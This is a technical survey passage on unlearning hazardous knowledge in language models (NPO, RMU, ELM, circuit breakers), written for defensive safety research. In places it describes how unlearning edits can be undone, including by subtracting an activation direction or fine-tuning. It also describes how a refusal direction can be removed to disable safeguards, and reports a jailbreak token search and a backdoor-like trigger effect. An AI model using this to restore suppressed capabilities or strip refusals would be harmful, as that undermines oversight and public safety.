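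Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) repeated the 5% test in *Simplicity Prevails* and published a fuller breakdown. Gradient ascent alone reduced utility from 0.62 to zero. NPO reached a forget quality of 0.79 and kept a utility of 0.57, but utility is an average, and NPO affected its components unevenly. On questions about real authors and general facts, which are far from the forget set, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones hardly changed. On questions about the 190 invented authors the model was supposed to remember, which are close to the forget set, the overlap fell from 0.98 to 0.47.

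The answers were mostly readable. One question was about the occupations of the parents of Hina Ameen, an invented author. The correct answer is that her father is a real estate agent and her mother is a doctor. The retrained model answered with a journalist and a schoolteacher. The NPO model answered with a research scientist and a counsellor, followed by a sentence that began with a stray German word.

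TOFU is a fairly easy test of capability removal, because the model learned the relevant facts in a brief round of fine-tuning just before the edit. Hazardous knowledge comes from pretraining and is connected to much of the model's other knowledge. Fan and colleagues used NPO to lower Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the biology part of WMDP from 65% to 26%, about chance, but its MMLU score also fell, from 59% to 44%.

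### SimNPO and the reference model

Fan and colleagues attribute some of NPO's problems to the ratio $r$. NPO measures progress relative to the reference model, so it pushes for the same proportional drop in every answer's probability, however strongly the model had memorized that answer. They call this reference model bias.

To test for it, they fine-tuned a model on half of a forget set, then ran NPO on both halves. Forget quality was 0.47 on the half the model had never seen and 0.00 on the half it had learned. Length has a similar effect. Small changes to many tokens add up to a large fall in the probability of a long answer, so NPO reduces that answer's weight after a smaller change per token. In a separate run, NPO scored 0.81 on the longer half of the answers and 0.58 on the shorter half. At the start of training, the model and the reference model are identical, so every answer has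 a weight of 1 and NPO's first steps are close to plain gradient ascent.

Their alternative, SimNPO, drops the reference model and uses the average probability per token. If the answer has $|y|$ tokens, let $\bar p = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$. In the form that Fan and colleagues use by default, the loss is

$$L_{\text{SimNPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\bigl(1 + \bar p^{\,\beta}\bigr)$$

Its gradient is that of gradient ascent times $\frac{2\bar p^{\,\beta}}{1+\bar p^{\,\beta}} \cdot \frac{1}{|y|}$. The weight now depends on the answer's current probability, regardless of its probability before training. With $\beta = 2.5$, the weight before division by length is 0.87 for a well-memorised answer with $\bar p = 0.9$ and 0.006 for a poorly remembered one with $\bar p = 0.1$, so training concentrates on the first and barely changes the second.

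In the half-memorised test, SimNPO scored 0.70 on both halves. In the standard 5% test, it reached a forget quality of 0.99 and a utility of 0.58, slightly better than NPO on both. However, *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) points out that without a reference model, SimNPO has no term to limit how far the model drifts from its original state, and reports a stark loss of utility even with a retain term. Fan and colleagues' own WMDP result fits this criticism. SimNPO matched NPO's 26% on biology, and its MMLU score of 48% was 4 points above NPO's but still 11 below the original model's.

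Another of their tests raises doubts about whether either method removes knowledge, because making a particular wording improbable removes the wording more reliably than the facts. The test used a model fine-tuned on a set of BBC news articles. NPO almost eliminated verbatim recitation, lowering that score from 58.3 to 2.5, but the model's score on questions about the articles' content only fell from 62.9 to 56.9. SimNPO lowered the question score to 44.8, still above the 33.3 scored by a model retrained without the articles.

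### Losses that specify a replacement

Gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO all lower the probability of one answer without specifying where that probability should go, so it could all move to a synonym. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) points out that negated cross-entropy lowers the target token's probability but doesn't guarantee higher entropy, which would mean that the probability is spread more evenly and the model is less certain.

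*Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents* (2026) shows how much a replacement for the unwanted behavior can matter. The experiment used recorded sequences of actions to apply NPO to an agent, which is a model that carries out a task through a series of actions. With examples from other tasks as the retain set, the agent's success on the target tasks dropped from 91.54% to 1.23%. With alternative ways of doing the same tasks as the retain set, it dropped only to 87.85%. A developer would prefer the first result when removing the ability altogether and the second when removing only one way of doing the task.

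The simplest replacement for an unwanted answer is a fixed reply, "I don't know". The model is trained with ordinary cross-entropy on that reply, and the method has the same weaknesses as refusal training. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, tried to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget 20 real people. Models trained this way treated questions about other people almost the same way, and their utility score on those questions was zero. Adding a term that penalised "I don't know" on the retain set raised the score to 0.53, against 0.61 for the original model.

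**Uniform output.** Yuan and colleagues prefer a loss that maximises entropy, which they call ME and others call MaxEnt. For each token in a forget example, it measures the distance between the model's distribution $P_t$ and a uniform distribution $U$ over all $K$ tokens in the vocabulary:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_t \,\|\, U) = \log K - H(P_t),$$

where $H$ is entropy. The loss reaches its floor of zero when every token is equally likely. Yuan and colleagues chose this target because a model with random weights also guesses at random, and such a model can't contain anything about the forget set. They also object to the usual goal of imitating a retrained model. When they examined one for TOFU, another model judged 74% of its answers about the missing authors to be hallucinations, meaning plausible inventions. If the subject were a real person, those inventions could do harm of their own.

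In the experiment with 20 real people, MaxEnt made the model forget more than NPO did and damaged it less. Utility on questions about other people was 0.49 with MaxEnt and 0.21 with NPO, although both methods had a retain term. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of short factual questions, fell from 51% to 49% with MaxEnt and to zero with NPO. Yuan and colleagues suspect that TriviaQA accuracy fell because the test's format resembles that of the forget set.

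Flattening the output is risky if training stops halfway. If the correct one-token answer still has a probability of 5%, someone who asks 100 times will see it at least once with a probability above 99%. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) therefore does the opposite and lowers the entropy on forget questions, on top of another unlearning method, so that repeated sampling leaks less. The two approaches conflict less than they seem to, because a completely uniform output and a confident wrong answer both leak almost nothing. The risk is higher for outputs between these two extremes.

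**Substitute text.** In 2023 Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich tried to make Llama-2-7B-chat forget the Harry Potter books by fine-tuning it on versions of the text that replaced details from the books with generic continuations. The loss is again ordinary cross-entropy, so training settles once the model has learned the substitutes. The edited model was fluent but kept much of its knowledge of the books. In *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) gave it a multiple-choice quiz on them. It scored 58.6%, compared with 66.4% for the original model, so learning different continuations had done little to stop it from recognising correct answers.

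**The model's own idea of a novice.** Gandikota and colleagues' method, Erasure of Language Memory or ELM, generates the replacement automatically. They run the original model on each forget document with two different introductions, one attributing the text to an expert in the subject ($c_-$) and the other to a novice ($c_+$). The target distribution for each next token is

$$P_{\text{target}}(x_t) \;\propto\; P(x_t)\left(\frac{P(x_t \mid c_+)}{P(x_t \mid c_-)}\right)^{\eta}$$

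All three probabilities also depend on the preceding text, and $\eta$ is now the strength of the edit. Suppose the next word can only be a technical term or a vague one. The original model gives the term a probability of 0.6, the novice introduction lowers it to 0.2, and the expert introduction raises it to 0.8. With $\eta = 1$, the term gets $0.6 \times 0.2/0.8 = 0.15$ and the vague word gets $0.4 \times 0.8/0.2 = 1.6$. After rescaling, the term's probability is about 0.09. ELM then trains the model to match this target on the forget set and its original predictions on the retain set. The loss on the forget set is lowest when the match is exact, and it then equals the entropy of the target.

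For small models, Gandikota and colleagues add a fluency term, which trains the model on text generated from the modified distribution. Without this term, Zephyr-7B lost the biology knowledge but wrote gibberish when asked about it. Models with 32 and 70 billion parameters didn't need the term.

Even the full method produces odd text. When asked about two families of viruses in vaccine development, the edited Zephyr-7B suggested that one might be "alpha dominant" and then that the subject was too dangerous to pursue. Other answers turned to video games or inspirational quotations. This may be partly because Gandikota and colleagues set the strength to $\eta = 500$. At that strength, the formula puts nearly all the probability on whichever token has the highest ratio of novice to expert probability, almost regardless of the probability the original model gave it. They acknowledge that the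 modification may be too aggressive in some cases.

### Outputs, floors and scores

| Loss | Floor | Output on forgotten material | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | None | Gibberish | TOFU utility 0.62 → 0.00 |
| NPO | Zero | Wrong answers, some repetition and stray words | WMDP biology 65% → 26%, MMLU 59% → 44% |
| SimNPO | Zero | Wrong answers, less repetition | WMDP biology 65% → 26%, MMLU 59% → 48% |
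| MaxEnt | Zero | Random tokens if training reaches the floor | Utility on other real people 0.61 → 0.49 |
| Substitute text | Zero | Fluent generic text | Harry Potter quiz 66.4% → 58.6%, MMLU 47.0% → 43.1% |
| ELM | Entropy of the target | Mostly fluent, often off the subject | WMDP biology 64.4% → 29.7%, MMLU 58.5% → 56.6% |

A lower bound on the loss prevents endless divergence, but it doesn't ensure that the model keeps its other abilities. NPO's loss has such a bound, yet a model trained with NPO still lost 15 points on MMLU.

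ELM has the best WMDP result in the table, and it also worked on larger models, lowering Llama-3-70B's score from 82.4% to 33.7% on biology but only from 77.7% to 75.2% on MMLU. But the choice of loss probably explains only part of its lead. ELM trains small add-on matrices in a few early layers, whereas Fan and colleagues let NPO and SimNPO change the whole model. When Gandikota and colleagues removed the restriction to small matrices, ELM lowered Zephyr-7B's scores to 25.4% on biology and 45.2% on MMLU, almost the same as NPO's results. RMU, which disrupts a model's activations, also changes only a few layers, and Fan and colleagues give this as the reason it preserved MMLU scores better than their own method. A fair comparison of losses would have to let each one change the same weights.

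### Which tokens to penalise

In the sentence about Hina Ameen's parents, the information to be forgotten is in "real estate agent" and "doctor". Gradient ascent also lowers the probability of "is", "a" and "and her mother". A model that had never heard of Hina Ameen would predict those words just as well, so suppressing them removes nothing about her. It also makes them less likely in many other sentences where the model needs to predict them. NPO and SimNPO have the same problem, because they compute a single weight for the whole answer and apply it to every token. They can even reach a low loss mainly by making the ordinary words improbable, while the probabilities of the two professions barely change.

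Token-level methods give each token its own weight $z_t$ between 0 and 1 and minimise $\sum_t z_t\,\ell_t(\theta)$, where $\ell_t$ is the forget loss on token $t$. These methods need a way to find the weights.

*Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (2025) compares the predictions of two assistant models, selects the tokens on which they differ most, and applies gradient ascent to short phrases around them. In *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026) need no extra model. They use the entropy of the model's prediction, which tends to be higher for informative words than for grammatical ones. Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Unlearning What Matters*, note that a deeply memorised fact can have low entropy because the model predicts it with high confidence. Their main signal is how much the probability of each answer token changes when the nouns in the question are masked. If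 a question is about someone's parents, masking that person's name should make "doctor" much less likely but hardly affect "and". Across three models, selecting tokens this way improved both forgetting and retention on TOFU and WMDP.

*Learning What to Forget* (Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion, 2026) counts a token as part of the information to forget if training can minimize its forget loss while keeping the retain loss near its minimum. Checking this directly would take a separate training run for every token, so the method instead trains a small scoring function alongside the model. This function uses the model's activations to assign each token a weight, with a limit on how many tokens it can select. Because the definition relies on the retain loss, the method works only as well as the retain set allows. If the retain set for a biosecurity edit contains no ordinary virology, the vocabulary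 of ordinary virology will look safe to forget.

Training against only the unwanted words in an answer still does much of the damage to the model's utility. Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, had ChatGPT-4 mark the unwanted words in TOFU answers and applied NPO to those alone. In their set-up, standard NPO reduced utility from 0.76 to 0.11, a much worse result than Fan and colleagues reported, and the selective version still reduced it by 74%. The model's loss on the general words rose even though training never penalised them, because predictions of all the words depend on the same weights. Zhou and colleagues had to add a second term that trained the model to keep predicting the general words. They also used a loss that lowers an unwanted token's own score, because a model can otherwise make the token less probable by raising the scores of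 all the others, which distorts its predictions generally.

Much of this evidence comes from TOFU, where the information to remove is often a name, a date or a job title. A laboratory method is harder to mark because its steps may consist almost entirely of common words such as "wait", "cool" and "repeat", and the hazardous part is their order.

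## Disrupting internal representations

NPO and its relatives compute the forget loss from the model's output probabilities. Other methods compute it from activations partway through the model, and aim to make the model's representation of hazardous text useless to later layers. The best known is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues published in 2024 together with WMDP. RMU is still a common baseline. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026), for example, builds on RMU and one of its variants.

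### How RMU works

The developer first picks a layer, usually an early one. For each token $t$ in a text, that layer passes on an activation $h_\theta(t)$, which in Zephyr-7B is a list of 4,096 numbers. The developer then draws a second list of the same length, with every entry a random number between 0 and 1, and rescales it to length 1. This list, $u$, is a direction in the space of activations, and it stays the same throughout training. The forget loss is the squared distance between each token's activation and a multiple $c$ of that direction:

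$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim F}\Bigl[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x} \bigl\| h_\theta(t) - c\,u \bigr\|^2\Bigr]$$

The retain loss has the same form, but its target is the activation that the reference model produces for the same token:

$$L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim R}\Bigl[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x} \bigl\| h_\theta(t) - h_{\text{ref}}(t) \bigr\|^2\Bigr]$$

Here $F$ and $R$ are the forget and retain sets and $|x|$ is the number of tokens in a text. Training minimises $L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}$. Li and colleagues chose layer 7, $c = 6.5$ and $\alpha = 1200$ for Zephyr-7B, and set $c$ to 300 for two larger models.

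Neither loss depends on anything after the chosen layer, so the later layers receive no gradient. Li and colleagues update only the chosen layer and the two before it. Within those three, they change only the blocks that process each token separately, where they believe the model stores knowledge. To remove both biology and cybersecurity, they alternate training steps between the two subjects.

The random direction has to stay fixed during training, because otherwise the targets average out to no change. *Beyond forgetting* (Huu-Tien, Nguyen et al., 2026) tested this with a version of RMU whose target is the original activation plus a random vector. Zephyr-7B's average WMDP score fell from 54.4% to 26.5% with one fixed vector, but only to 53.1% with a new vector at every step, which also left the direction of the activations almost unchanged. The average squared distance to a set of targets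 is smallest at their mean, and since the random vectors average to zero, that mean is the original activation.

The choice of retain text matters too. Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology papers and programming text for this, but RMU worked better with Wikipedia articles on general subjects. When the retain text resembled the forget text, training on the retain text retaught the model what RMU was meant to remove.

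### Why later layers can't use the activations

An earlier version of the method pushed activations towards those of a model posing as a novice. Li and colleagues found that it worked by making the activations larger, and that the novice direction contributed nothing. They suggest that later layers have difficulty processing activations of unusual size. In Yi-34B, a model with 34 billion parameters, the size of the activations on hazardous text rose sharply after about 200 steps. On harmless biology and computing text, which neither loss included, the size stayed close to that in the original model.

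Huu-Tien, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, give a fuller account. Suppose training succeeds, so that every token of a hazardous text has the activation $cu + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small error. If $g$ stands for all the later layers and $W$ for the final step that turns activations into a score for each possible next token, the scores are approximately

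$$W g(cu + \epsilon) \;\approx\; W g(cu) + W J \epsilon,$$

where $J$ measures how strongly the output of $g$ responds to small changes in its input. The first term is the same for every hazardous text. A question about anthrax and one about smallpox reach the later layers as nearly identical lists of numbers, and only the error can tell them apart. If the error is random, the answer will be too, which fits the low confidence and nonsense that RMU models produce.

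In practice, the error may still contain some information about the text, but a longer constant vector reduces its effect on later layers. Each layer in these models rescales its input to a standard size before using it. If an error of length 3 sits at right angles to a constant vector of length 300, it makes up about 1% of the rescaled input. With a constant vector of length 3, it would make up about 70%. Shrinking the activations should then do little harm, since rescaling would enlarge them again. A test in *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) fits this explanation. With a target of zero, Zephyr-7B's average WMDP score fell only from 54.8% to 53.9%.

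### The 2024 results

Li and colleagues tested RMU on three open models. The last two columns are MMLU subjects close to the hazardous ones.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU | Virology | Computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% | 52.4% → 25.9% | 65.0% → 45.0% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 57.2% → 22.3% | 84.0% → 46.0% |
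| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% | 50.0% → 34.3% | 80.0% → 58.0% |

Guessing scores 25%, so Zephyr-7B's accuracy on biology fell from 38.7 points above chance to 6.2 points above it. Zephyr-7B kept about 16% of its above-chance accuracy, compared with 11% for Yi-34B and 18% for Mixtral.

The edit was only partly selective. Zephyr-7B's score on the chemistry part of WMDP, which Li and colleagues did not try to lower, stayed at 45.8%, and its score on college biology fell only from 68.1% to 63.2%. But its virology score fell to about chance level. General Wikipedia articles contain little virology, so the retain loss did not distinguish introductory virology from the dangerous kind.

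### Hidden or erased?

Li and colleagues used linear probes to check whether the knowledge was still inside the model. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts the right answer from a weighted sum of the activations. The researchers trained probes at every layer on half of the WMDP questions and tested them on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than chance. From this, the researchers concluded that RMU does more than mask the information superficially.

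They also attacked Yi-34B with a program that searches for a string of odd tokens that makes a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. The original model complied within 50 search steps. The edited model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, though the test covered only two prompts.

Even so, they say that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", because it changes only three layers. Fine-tuning on the cyber forget set restored a model's cyber score.

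Later evidence supports the remark. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Huu-Tien, Thanh-Tung and colleagues, 2025) computed the average difference between an edited model's activations and the original model's at each layer, then removed that direction from the edited model's activations. This raised Zephyr-7B's biology score after RMU from 28.0% to 64.0%, against 64.5% before the edit. An attacker who had the original model would not need this method, but the result is strong evidence that the later layers could still answer the questions and that the misdirected activations had kept them from doing so. This also explains why the probes failed. A probe can only find an answer that the model has computed, and a model whose later layers receive nearly the same input for every question never computes it. RMU is therefore much closer to suppressing the capability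 than to removing it.

### Scaling the target to the activations

A fixed $c$ suits some layers better than others. Activations tend to grow from one layer to the next, so a target of length 6.5 may be large for layer 7 and small for layer 25. When the activations are longer than the target, the forget loss trains the model to shrink them. Huu-Tien, Pham and colleagues found that the loss fails to converge in this case, which makes RMU less effective in middle and late layers. Late layers are also less sensitive to noise, so disrupting them takes a larger disturbance.

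Adaptive RMU, a variant of RMU, makes the target's length proportional to the length of the reference model's activation on the same text, so the target is $\beta\,\|h_{\text{ref}}\|\,u$. With $\beta = 3$, an activation of length 2 gets a target of length 6, and one of length 40 gets a target of length 120. The developer still has to choose $\beta$, but the method now works at most layers and needs no extra computation.

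### Choosing which features to disturb

RMU overwrites all the numbers in an activation, including those that the model also needs for harmless text. The selective version from Chen and colleagues, SRMU, gives each position in the list its own weight. If $v_f$ and $v_r$ are a position's average activations on the forget set and the retain set, the weight is

$$I = \log\Bigl(1 + \frac{v_f}{v_r + \epsilon}\Bigr),$$

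divided by the largest such value so that no weight exceeds 1. In this formula, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A position that averages 4 on hazardous text and 1 on harmless text gets a raw weight of 1.61. With the averages reversed it gets 0.22, so its target is only about a seventh as large. SRMU then gives each position a random sign, plus or minus, and pushes it in that direction.

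Chen and colleagues compared the three methods on Zephyr-7B with two kinds of retain text. In the harder test, the retain text came from the same field as the forget set, and more than a fifth of the words overlapped.

| Retain text | Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before the edit) | None | 64.7% | 44.8% | 58.5% |
| Wikipedia | RMU | 28.8% | 28.0% | 56.9% |
| Wikipedia | Adaptive RMU | 25.3% | 26.7% | 55.0% |
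| Wikipedia | SRMU | 28.5% | 25.8% | 57.1% |
| Same field | RMU | 48.5% | 41.1% | 51.9% |
| Same field | Adaptive RMU | 49.3% | 37.7% | 51.2% |
| Same field | SRMU | 38.3% | 37.1% | 52.5% |

With Wikipedia as the retain text, adaptive RMU removes the most biology knowledge and lowers the MMLU score the most. SRMU's lead over RMU on biology is 0.3 points, too small to be meaningful on a test of 1,273 questions. With retain text from the same field, its lead is 10 points, a real improvement, but the model still keeps a third of its above-chance accuracy in biology and loses 6 points on MMLU. Such retain text is meant to protect subjects like virology, but Chen and colleagues report only the overall MMLU score, so it is unclear whether SRMU protects them.

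The weights seem to matter more than the signs. When Chen and colleagues replaced the random signs with an ordinary random direction, the average WMDP score rose by only 0.4 points and MMLU fell by 0.4. When they dropped the weights, MMLU fell to 51.7%. Some of that drop may be due to the size of the push, since every position gets the full push without weights.

### Representation noising and rerouting

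Two related methods from 2024 do not use a single fixed target. Domenic Rosati and colleagues designed representation noising to make a model hard to fine-tune for harmful purposes. Because RMU's edit is shallow, representation noising acts on activations throughout the model. Its main loss term pushes the distribution of activations on harmful text towards Gaussian noise. Two further terms apply gradient ascent to harmful answers and ordinary training to harmless ones. If the activations at every depth carry little information about the harmful text, fine-tuning should have less information to use. Matching a noise distribution also leaves no obvious single direction for an attacker to subtract.

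Andy Zou and colleagues' representation rerouting, better known as "circuit breakers", specifies only what the activations should move away from. Its forget loss is

$$L_{\text{reroute}} = \max\bigl(0,\; \cos(h_\theta, h_{\text{ref}})\bigr)$$

The cosine is 1 when the new activation points the same way as the reference model's and 0 when the two are at right angles. The loss stops changing the activation once the cosine reaches 0, and the developer has no $c$ to tune. A retain term like RMU's limits changes to other activations, and its weight grows during training while the weight of the rerouting term falls.

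Rerouting also differs from RMU in its training examples, which are mostly harmful replies to harmful requests. The edited model therefore breaks down when it begins to produce such a reply, whatever the subject. This makes rerouting a defence against jailbreaks, closer in purpose to refusal training than to removing knowledge of a field.

### Harmless prompts with hazardous words

RMU's forget loss applies to every token in a hazardous text, so the model may come to associate individual words with the disruptive target. Huu-Tien, Thanh-Tung and colleagues tested this by replacing one wrong answer in each of a set of MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the biology forget set. One anatomy question is about the effect of compressing the facial nerve. The right answer, paralysis of the facial muscles, stays on the list, and a virus is so implausible an answer that the change,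 if anything, makes the question easier.

Accuracy was 19.0% lower than the original Zephyr-7B's after RMU and 30.2% lower after adaptive RMU. These are relative drops, so a model that scored 58% would fall to about 47% with RMU and 40% with adaptive RMU. Methods that act on output probabilities were more fragile, with an average drop of 43.3% across six versions of NPO, SimNPO and DPO, compared with 23.3% for three methods that act on activations.

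Longer phrases lowered the score more. The model trained with RMU scored 57.0% on the unaltered questions, 52.7% with a two-word phrase from the forget set among the wrong answers, and 41.8% with a sixteen-word phrase. The amount of irrelevant text in the question may explain part of that decline.

Huu-Tien and colleagues compare this to a backdoor, a trigger word that an attacker plants in a model during training to set off bad behaviour, except that here the developer plants it by accident. When the trigger word appears, its activation moves towards $cu$, and the disturbance spreads to the tokens after it. Accuracy on the altered questions fell as $c$ or $\beta$ rose, so the large targets that block hazardous answers also make the side effect worse. This favours editing early layers, where smaller targets are enough.

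To fix this, the researchers add a little random noise to the activations that serve as targets in the retain loss, so that the model learns to tolerate small disturbances. This recovered 82% of the accuracy that adaptive RMU had lost on the SARS-CoV-2 questions, but only 34% of what RMU had lost. With longer phrases, it didn't help RMU at all. The noise also raised RMU's WMDP biology score from 28.0% to 30.5%.

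The fragility matters most to users in ordinary professional work. A hospital administrator who mentions a virus in passing while asking about a staff rota should get the same quality of help as anyone else.

### Side effects of the target direction

*Beyond forgetting*, which first appeared in January 2026, shows that the choice of target direction can change how a model behaves on subjects unrelated to the forget set. Direction can therefore matter even if the size of the target accounts for most of the unlearning.

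Huu-Tien and colleagues replaced the random direction with one that represents a concept. They trained a linear probe to distinguish the model's activations on two sets of prompts that differ in the concept, such as harmful and harmless instructions, and used the probe's weights as the direction. They then trained the model to add a multiple of this direction to its activations on WMDP's forget texts, with Wikipedia articles as the retain set.

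| Direction added | Model and test | Before | Concept direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Llama-3-8B, harmless instructions refused | 3.8% | 100.0% | 4.8% |
| Positive sentiment | Zephyr-7B, negative film reviews recognised | 82.5% | 43.9% | 77.1% |
| Truthfulness | Zephyr-7B, multiple-choice test of common misconceptions | 39.0% | 44.9% | 38.4% |
| "Name the capital" | Zephyr-7B, capital given when shown only a country | 24.6% | 69.0% | 11.2% |

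None of these tests involves weapons. The direction added for hazardous texts evidently also affected other prompts, probably because the retain loss uses encyclopedia articles, which contain few instructions or film reviews. Adding the same directions while the model runs, without training, also changed its behaviour but did not selectively lower WMDP scores.

Some of the changes are welcome, and a developer could try to get unlearning and a more truthful model from one edit. But an edit that looks like a safety measure can also disable a model's other safeguards, by accident or on purpose. In a second version of the method, Huu-Tien and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the activations on hazardous text instead of adding it, and Llama-3-8B's refusals of harmful instructions fell from 98.1% to 1.9%.

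A random direction is safer but not entirely safe. Huu-Tien and colleagues prove that a direction drawn uniformly at random is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to any given concept. With 4,096 dimensions, the chance that the cosine between them exceeds 0.05 in absolute value is at most 1.2%. The proof doesn't cover the original RMU, which uses only positive random entries, so its directions all lie about 30 degrees from the direction whose entries are all equal. Random targets also caused at least one serious failure in the experiments. A Mistral-7B model edited this way recognised 6.1% of positive film reviews, down from 89.8%, because it gave no valid answer to most of them.

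The usual pair of tests, WMDP and MMLU, would not detect most of this. On those tests alone, the Llama-3-8B model that refused every harmless instruction would look like a successful edit, since it scored 31.8% on WMDP and its 62.5% on MMLU was only 1.3 points below the original model's score.

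## Limiting damage to other capabilities

Most unlearning methods add a retain term to the loss to protect the model's other abilities. RMU has one, but it still reduced Zephyr-7B's virology score to chance. Retain terms can fail because a retain set never covers everything worth keeping, and because a weight change that lowers the unlearning loss can raise the retain loss, and vice versa.

### Forms of the retain term

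The simplest retain term is the cross-entropy on the retain set, $L_R$. A common alternative compares the model's predictions with those of the reference model:

$$L_{\text{KL}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim R}\Bigl[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\bigl(P_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) \,\|\, P_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Suppose a retain text contains "The museum is in London", and after "in" the reference model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5 and "London" 0.3. Training with cross-entropy raises the probability of "London" towards 1 and lowers that of "Paris". The KL term is lowest when, at each position, every word in the vocabulary keeps the probability the reference model gave it. Cross-entropy therefore keeps fitting the model to the retain text, which is the overfitting that Entesari and colleagues object to, while the KL term preserves the reference model's behaviour,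 including its mistakes. To use the KL term, the developer has to run the reference model alongside the new one or store its predictions.

A third form, which RMU uses, matches activations at a chosen layer. If they match exactly, everything the later layers compute from them stays the same. But a squared distance penalises all changes to an activation equally, including changes that would not affect the later layers. Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, tried adding such a term to a cross-entropy retain loss and saw no improvement, though they suspect capability benchmarks might have shown one.

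The KL and activation terms both start at zero, their minimum, because the model is still identical to the reference model. Their gradients are therefore also zero at first, and the terms affect training only after some damage has occurred. Cross-entropy usually has a nonzero gradient from the first step, which makes it the natural choice for methods that use the retain gradient to restrict the direction of each update.

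### When the two gradients conflict

Let $u$ be the gradient of the unlearning loss, which falls as the model forgets, and $r$ the gradient of the retain loss. For a small change $\Delta\theta$ in the weights,

$$\Delta L_R \approx r \cdot \Delta\theta$$

The change in the retain loss is about the sum, over all weights, of each weight's change times its retain gradient. A step of size $h$ on the unlearning loss alone changes the weights by $\Delta\theta = -hu$, where $u$ is the gradient of that loss, so the retain loss changes by about $-h\,(r \cdot u)$, where $r$ is the retain gradient. When $r \cdot u$ is negative, the two gradients conflict and the retain loss rises.

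In a model with three weights, where $u = (0.6, -0.4, 0.2)$ and $r = (-0.5, -0.3, 0.1)$, the change to the first weight raises the retain loss by $0.30h$. The changes to the second and third lower it by $0.12h$ and $0.02h$, so it rises by $0.16h$ overall. Removing the part of $u$ that lies along $r$ avoids this rise, as does dropping every coordinate in which $u$ and $r$ have opposite signs.

| Rule | Direction used in place of $u$ | Retain loss | Unlearning loss |
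|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step | (0.6, −0.4, 0.2) | rises by 0.16h | falls by 0.56h |
| Projection | (0.37, −0.54, 0.25) | unchanged | falls by 0.49h |
| Matching signs only | (0, −0.4, 0.2) | falls by 0.14h | falls by 0.20h |

Projection costs little here, while the sign rule gives up almost two thirds of the progress on forgetting.

Adding a retain term with weight $\lambda$ changes the direction to $u + \lambda r$. The retain loss then falls only if $\lambda\|r\|^2$ exceeds $-u \cdot r$, which in this example requires $\lambda > 0.46$. With $\lambda = 1$, both losses fall. If $u$ becomes ten times as long while $r$ stays the same, the threshold rises to 4.6, and $\lambda = 1$ no longer keeps the retain loss from rising. This is a danger with gradient ascent because its steps stay large after the model has forgotten, while the retain gradient of a well-trained model tends to be small. Wu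 and Harandi (2025), in *MUNBa*, call this dominance and list it beside conflict as a reason simply adding the two objectives works badly.

In *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the conflict between the forget and retain gradients while removing cyber knowledge from Zephyr-7B. They used gradient ascent to forget and a cross-entropy loss on Wikipedia text to retain, and the cosine between the two gradients averaged −0.40 over 100 steps. When they removed biology knowledge the same way, the model's MMLU score fell from 59.8% to 25.1%. Without any retain term it fell to 24.7%, so the retain term preserved almost none of the lost MMLU performance.

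### Equalising the gradients

Normalised gradient difference, or NGDiff, deals with dominance by giving both gradients the same length before adding them. Bu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning as multi-task optimization*, use the direction

$$g = \frac{r}{\|r\|} + \frac{u}{\|u\|}$$

If $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients, then $r \cdot g = \|r\|(1+\cos\varphi)$ and $u \cdot g = \|u\|(1+\cos\varphi)$. Neither product can be negative, so to first order a step along $-g$ never raises either loss. In the three-weight example, the retain loss falls by $0.38h$ and the unlearning loss by $0.48h$. Making $u$ ten times as long does not change the direction of the step.

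The guarantee holds only for small steps. Over a longer step, a direction that lowers the loss at first can end up raising it, because the loss curves. NGDiff therefore adjusts its step size every ten steps. It measures the retain loss at the current weights, one step ahead and one step back, fits a parabola through the three values, and chooses the step size that reaches the parabola's lowest point. On the small model Phi-1.5, this raised the score on retained questions from 0.61 to 0.75.

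Bu and colleagues tested NGDiff on TOFU's invented authors, with 10% of them to forget. On Llama-2-7B, fixed, equal weights on forgetting and retention reduced verbatim recall of the forget set from 1.00 to 0.01, but also reduced the score on retained questions from 1.00 to 0.32. With nine tenths of the weight on retention, the model scored 0.85 on retained questions but still had a recall of 0.81 on the forget set. NGDiff reduced recall to 0.002 and scored 0.72 on retained questions. On Falcon-1B, NGDiff scored only 0.43 on retained questions, while a method that divides each loss by its own size scored 0.52, with slightly more recall of the forget set.

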